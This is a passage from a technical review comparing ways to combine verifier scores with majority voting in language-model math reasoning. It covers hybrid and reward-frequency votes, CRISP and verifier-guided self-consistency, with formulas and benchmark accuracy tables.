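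The switch suits the pattern Li and colleagues found, where verifiers mostly hurt on easy questions and helped on the hardest. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern on 500 MATH problems with 128 samples each from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The vote was reliably right when more than 60 samples reached the correct answer, and often wrong when fewer than 20 did. The PRM recovered some of those rare correct answers but made mistakes on questions where the vote was reliably right.

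The choice of rule could matter on fewer than 150 problems, because all 128 samples were right on more than half of the problems and none were right on roughly 100.

A distribution shift can make the hybrid vote rely on the PRM more often just as the PRM's scores become less reliable. On harder or less familiar questions, the generator's answers scatter, so the most common answer is less likely to reach the threshold of half the samples. Below that threshold, nothing limits the PRM's influence. If 45 of 100 samples agree but a lone wrong solution has the highest score, the hybrid vote returns the lone solution. Using Majority-of-the-Bests instead of best-of-N for these questions would limit that risk, though Han and colleagues did not test the combination. If a wrong answer reaches the threshold, the hybrid vote returns it regardless of the PRM's scores.

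Their other rule, the weighted reward-frequency vote, always uses both signals. For each answer it computes the average score and the number of votes. It then rescales each of these so that the lowest value among the answers to that question becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An answer's total is

$$\gamma\,\hat m_a+(1-\gamma)\,\hat f_a$$

where $\hat m_a$ is the rescaled average score, $\hat f_a$ is the rescaled number of votes, and $\gamma$ was 0.5 in the experiments.

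In the ten-candidate example from the beginning, the answers 12, 15 and 20 have average scores of 0.41, 0.69 and 0.93 and receive 5, 4 and 1 votes. With $\gamma=0.5$, their totals are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.50, so 15 wins, as it does in an ordinary weighted vote. The most common answer, 12, wins if $\gamma$ is below about 0.32, and 20 wins with its single vote if $\gamma$ is above about 0.62.

The rescaling stretches even meaningless differences in score to the full range, so a useless verifier whose scores barely vary still supplies half of the total. Suppose nine samples agree on an answer with an average score of 0.80, and one sample gives a different answer and scores 0.81. Both answers then total 0.5, a tie despite the nine-to-one vote. Weighting each vote by its raw score would instead give 7.2 against 0.81.

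Han and colleagues tested both rules with three PRMs on MATH and on 400 questions from GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. With the Qwen generator, both rules beat the plain vote and best-of-N for every PRM on both datasets, and the reward-frequency vote was usually more dependable. With GPT-4o and 128 samples, both rules beat both baselines in four of six settings. In the other two, both on GSM-Plus, the plain vote did much worse than the PRM, and the rules did not improve on the PRM alone. Han and colleagues published the accuracies only as curves, without exact figures, so the sizes of the gains are hard to judge.

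These experiments show that the two signals complement each other in mathematics, the domain the PRMs were trained on. They did not test how well a fixed threshold or an equal weight works in other domains.

### Adding up scores and stopping early

CRISP, the method of Li and colleagues, combines a weighted vote with further rounds of sampling. It starts with 16 solutions. If they all give the same answer, it stops and returns that answer. Otherwise, it rescales the verifier's scores and adds them up for each answer. It then keeps the first few steps of the best-scored solutions from the leading answers and has the generator write new completions. It adds the new solutions to the old ones and, after a few rounds, returns the answer with the highest total.

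Stopping early saves computation on easy questions. On GSM8K, CRISP generated about 3,500 tokens per question, compared with 6,300 for best-of-N. But when all 16 answers agree, the verifier can't affect which answer is selected, so stopping only prevents it from changing the answer in later rounds by influencing what the generator writes.

A higher threshold gives the vote more influence, because the rule then stops and returns the most common answer even when there are a few different answers. With Qwen2.5-3B, raising the threshold from two answers to five increased accuracy from 90% to 92% on GSM8K but lowered it from 73% to 70% on MATH. This fits the idea that easier questions need the verifier less, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

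CRISP did well with a good verifier, averaging 76.8% over five runs on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B and a PRM, compared with 68.6% for a weighted vote and 65.2% for best-of-N. Most of this gain came from parts of CRISP that do not resemble voting. When Li and colleagues removed the summing of scores, accuracy with the PRM fell from 78% to 75%. It fell to 76% without early stopping and to 72% without the reuse of good opening steps.

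With a poor verifier, the ORM that had led best-of-N to wrong answers, CRISP scored 49% on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, eight points below the plain vote and four below a simple weighted vote. CRISP reuses steps from highly scored solutions, which produces more solutions like them. If the ORM gives a high score to a solution with a bad opening, the next round can therefore give a rare mistake more votes.

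### Steering the generator and then taking a plain vote

Verifier-guided self-consistency, from Fadeeva and colleagues, also uses scores while the generator is writing, but it accepts or rejects each step at random and ends with a plain vote. The generator proposes a next step. A PRM estimates the probability $V$ that the step is correct, and a second model estimates the probability $Q$ that the solution will eventually succeed. The system accepts the step with probability

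$$(V\,Q)^{\alpha}$$

and otherwise asks for another proposal. After five rejections it picks one of the five at random, with odds that favour the higher-scored ones. It writes five solutions independently in this way and returns their most common answer.

The trust exponent $\alpha$ sets the verifier's weight. At $\alpha=0$ the system accepts every first proposal, which is ordinary self-consistency with five samples. If one step's product $VQ$ is twice another's, its acceptance probability is twice as high at $\alpha=1$, 32 times as high at $\alpha=5$ and 1,024 times as high at $\alpha=10$.

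Fadeeva and colleagues also bound how far errors in the scores can move the result. Suppose the logarithm of every complete solution's score is within $\delta$ of its ideal value. The probability of any outcome, under the distribution that the method tries to sample from, is then off by at most

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\delta}{2}\right)$$

With $\delta=0.1$, this limit is 0.05 at $\alpha=1$, 0.46 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.76 at $\alpha=20$. A high exponent therefore needs much more accurate scores.

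The next table gives the accuracy in per cent with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the generator and verifiers trained on mathematics.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | Science | Commonsense | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, 5 samples | 75.2 | 35.4 | 59.0 | 40.9 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| Plain vote, 25 samples | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Guided, $\alpha=1$ | 80.1 | 43.3 | 66.5 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 59.5 |
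| Guided, $\alpha=5$ | 81.2 | 44.4 | 70.1 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 61.9 |
| Guided, $\alpha=10$ | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| Guided, $\alpha=20$ | 80.6 | 45.4 | 69.6 | 54.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The guided method also beat the plain vote outside mathematics, where beam search by step scores had done badly. Better scores explain part of its advantage over beam search, which did not use $Q$. When beam search ranked paths by $V$ times $Q$, its average over the five datasets rose from 46.0% to 53.6%, and a vote among its final paths reached 60.8%. Random acceptance and independent solutions probably account for much of the remaining difference.

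With the same verifiers and $\alpha=5$, the guided method also beat the 25-sample vote for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on all five datasets, including the science questions on which weighting Llama's votes had lowered accuracy. However, with the Qwen generator and $\alpha=10$, the guided method used over six times as much computation as the 25-sample vote, mainly because the verifiers are larger than the generator.

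The best exponent is uncertain. It is 10 in the table, but it was usually between 3 and 5 in a separate test on 100-question samples from three datasets, and Fadeeva and colleagues elsewhere recommend 10 to 20. They used known answers to compare these values, so a developer without labels has to guess. The error bound supports a low guess on unfamiliar material.

To test the effect of unreliable scores directly, they added random noise to the logits of both $V$ and $Q$ on 100 questions each from MATH, OlympiadBench and the science set. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased. The guided method held up comparatively well, most clearly on science questions, where beam search lost more accuracy. But independent noise is a mild test because it differs from step to step and from solution to solution, so a vote can average much of it away. A verifier scoring unfamiliar material may instead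 make the same mistake on every solution.

On the dictionary question about the word "pink", the guided method returned the same wrong answer as the weighted vote, because the PRM scored reasoning higher when it treated the guide words as a matter of meaning. A final plain vote gives no protection once the verifier has influenced all the solutions being counted in the same direction.

Guidance also uses up samples that could have been included in a majority vote. With the small ReProbe verifier on commonsense questions, the guided method scored between 39.2% and 45.1% depending on $\alpha$, while a plain vote over 25 samples scored 47.8%. A plain vote over five samples scored 39.8%, so the shortfall came largely from voting over only five solutions, and lowering $\alpha$ to zero would not recover it. A developer who stops trusting the verifier would also need to stop generating proposals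 for it and use that computation to generate more independent solutions.
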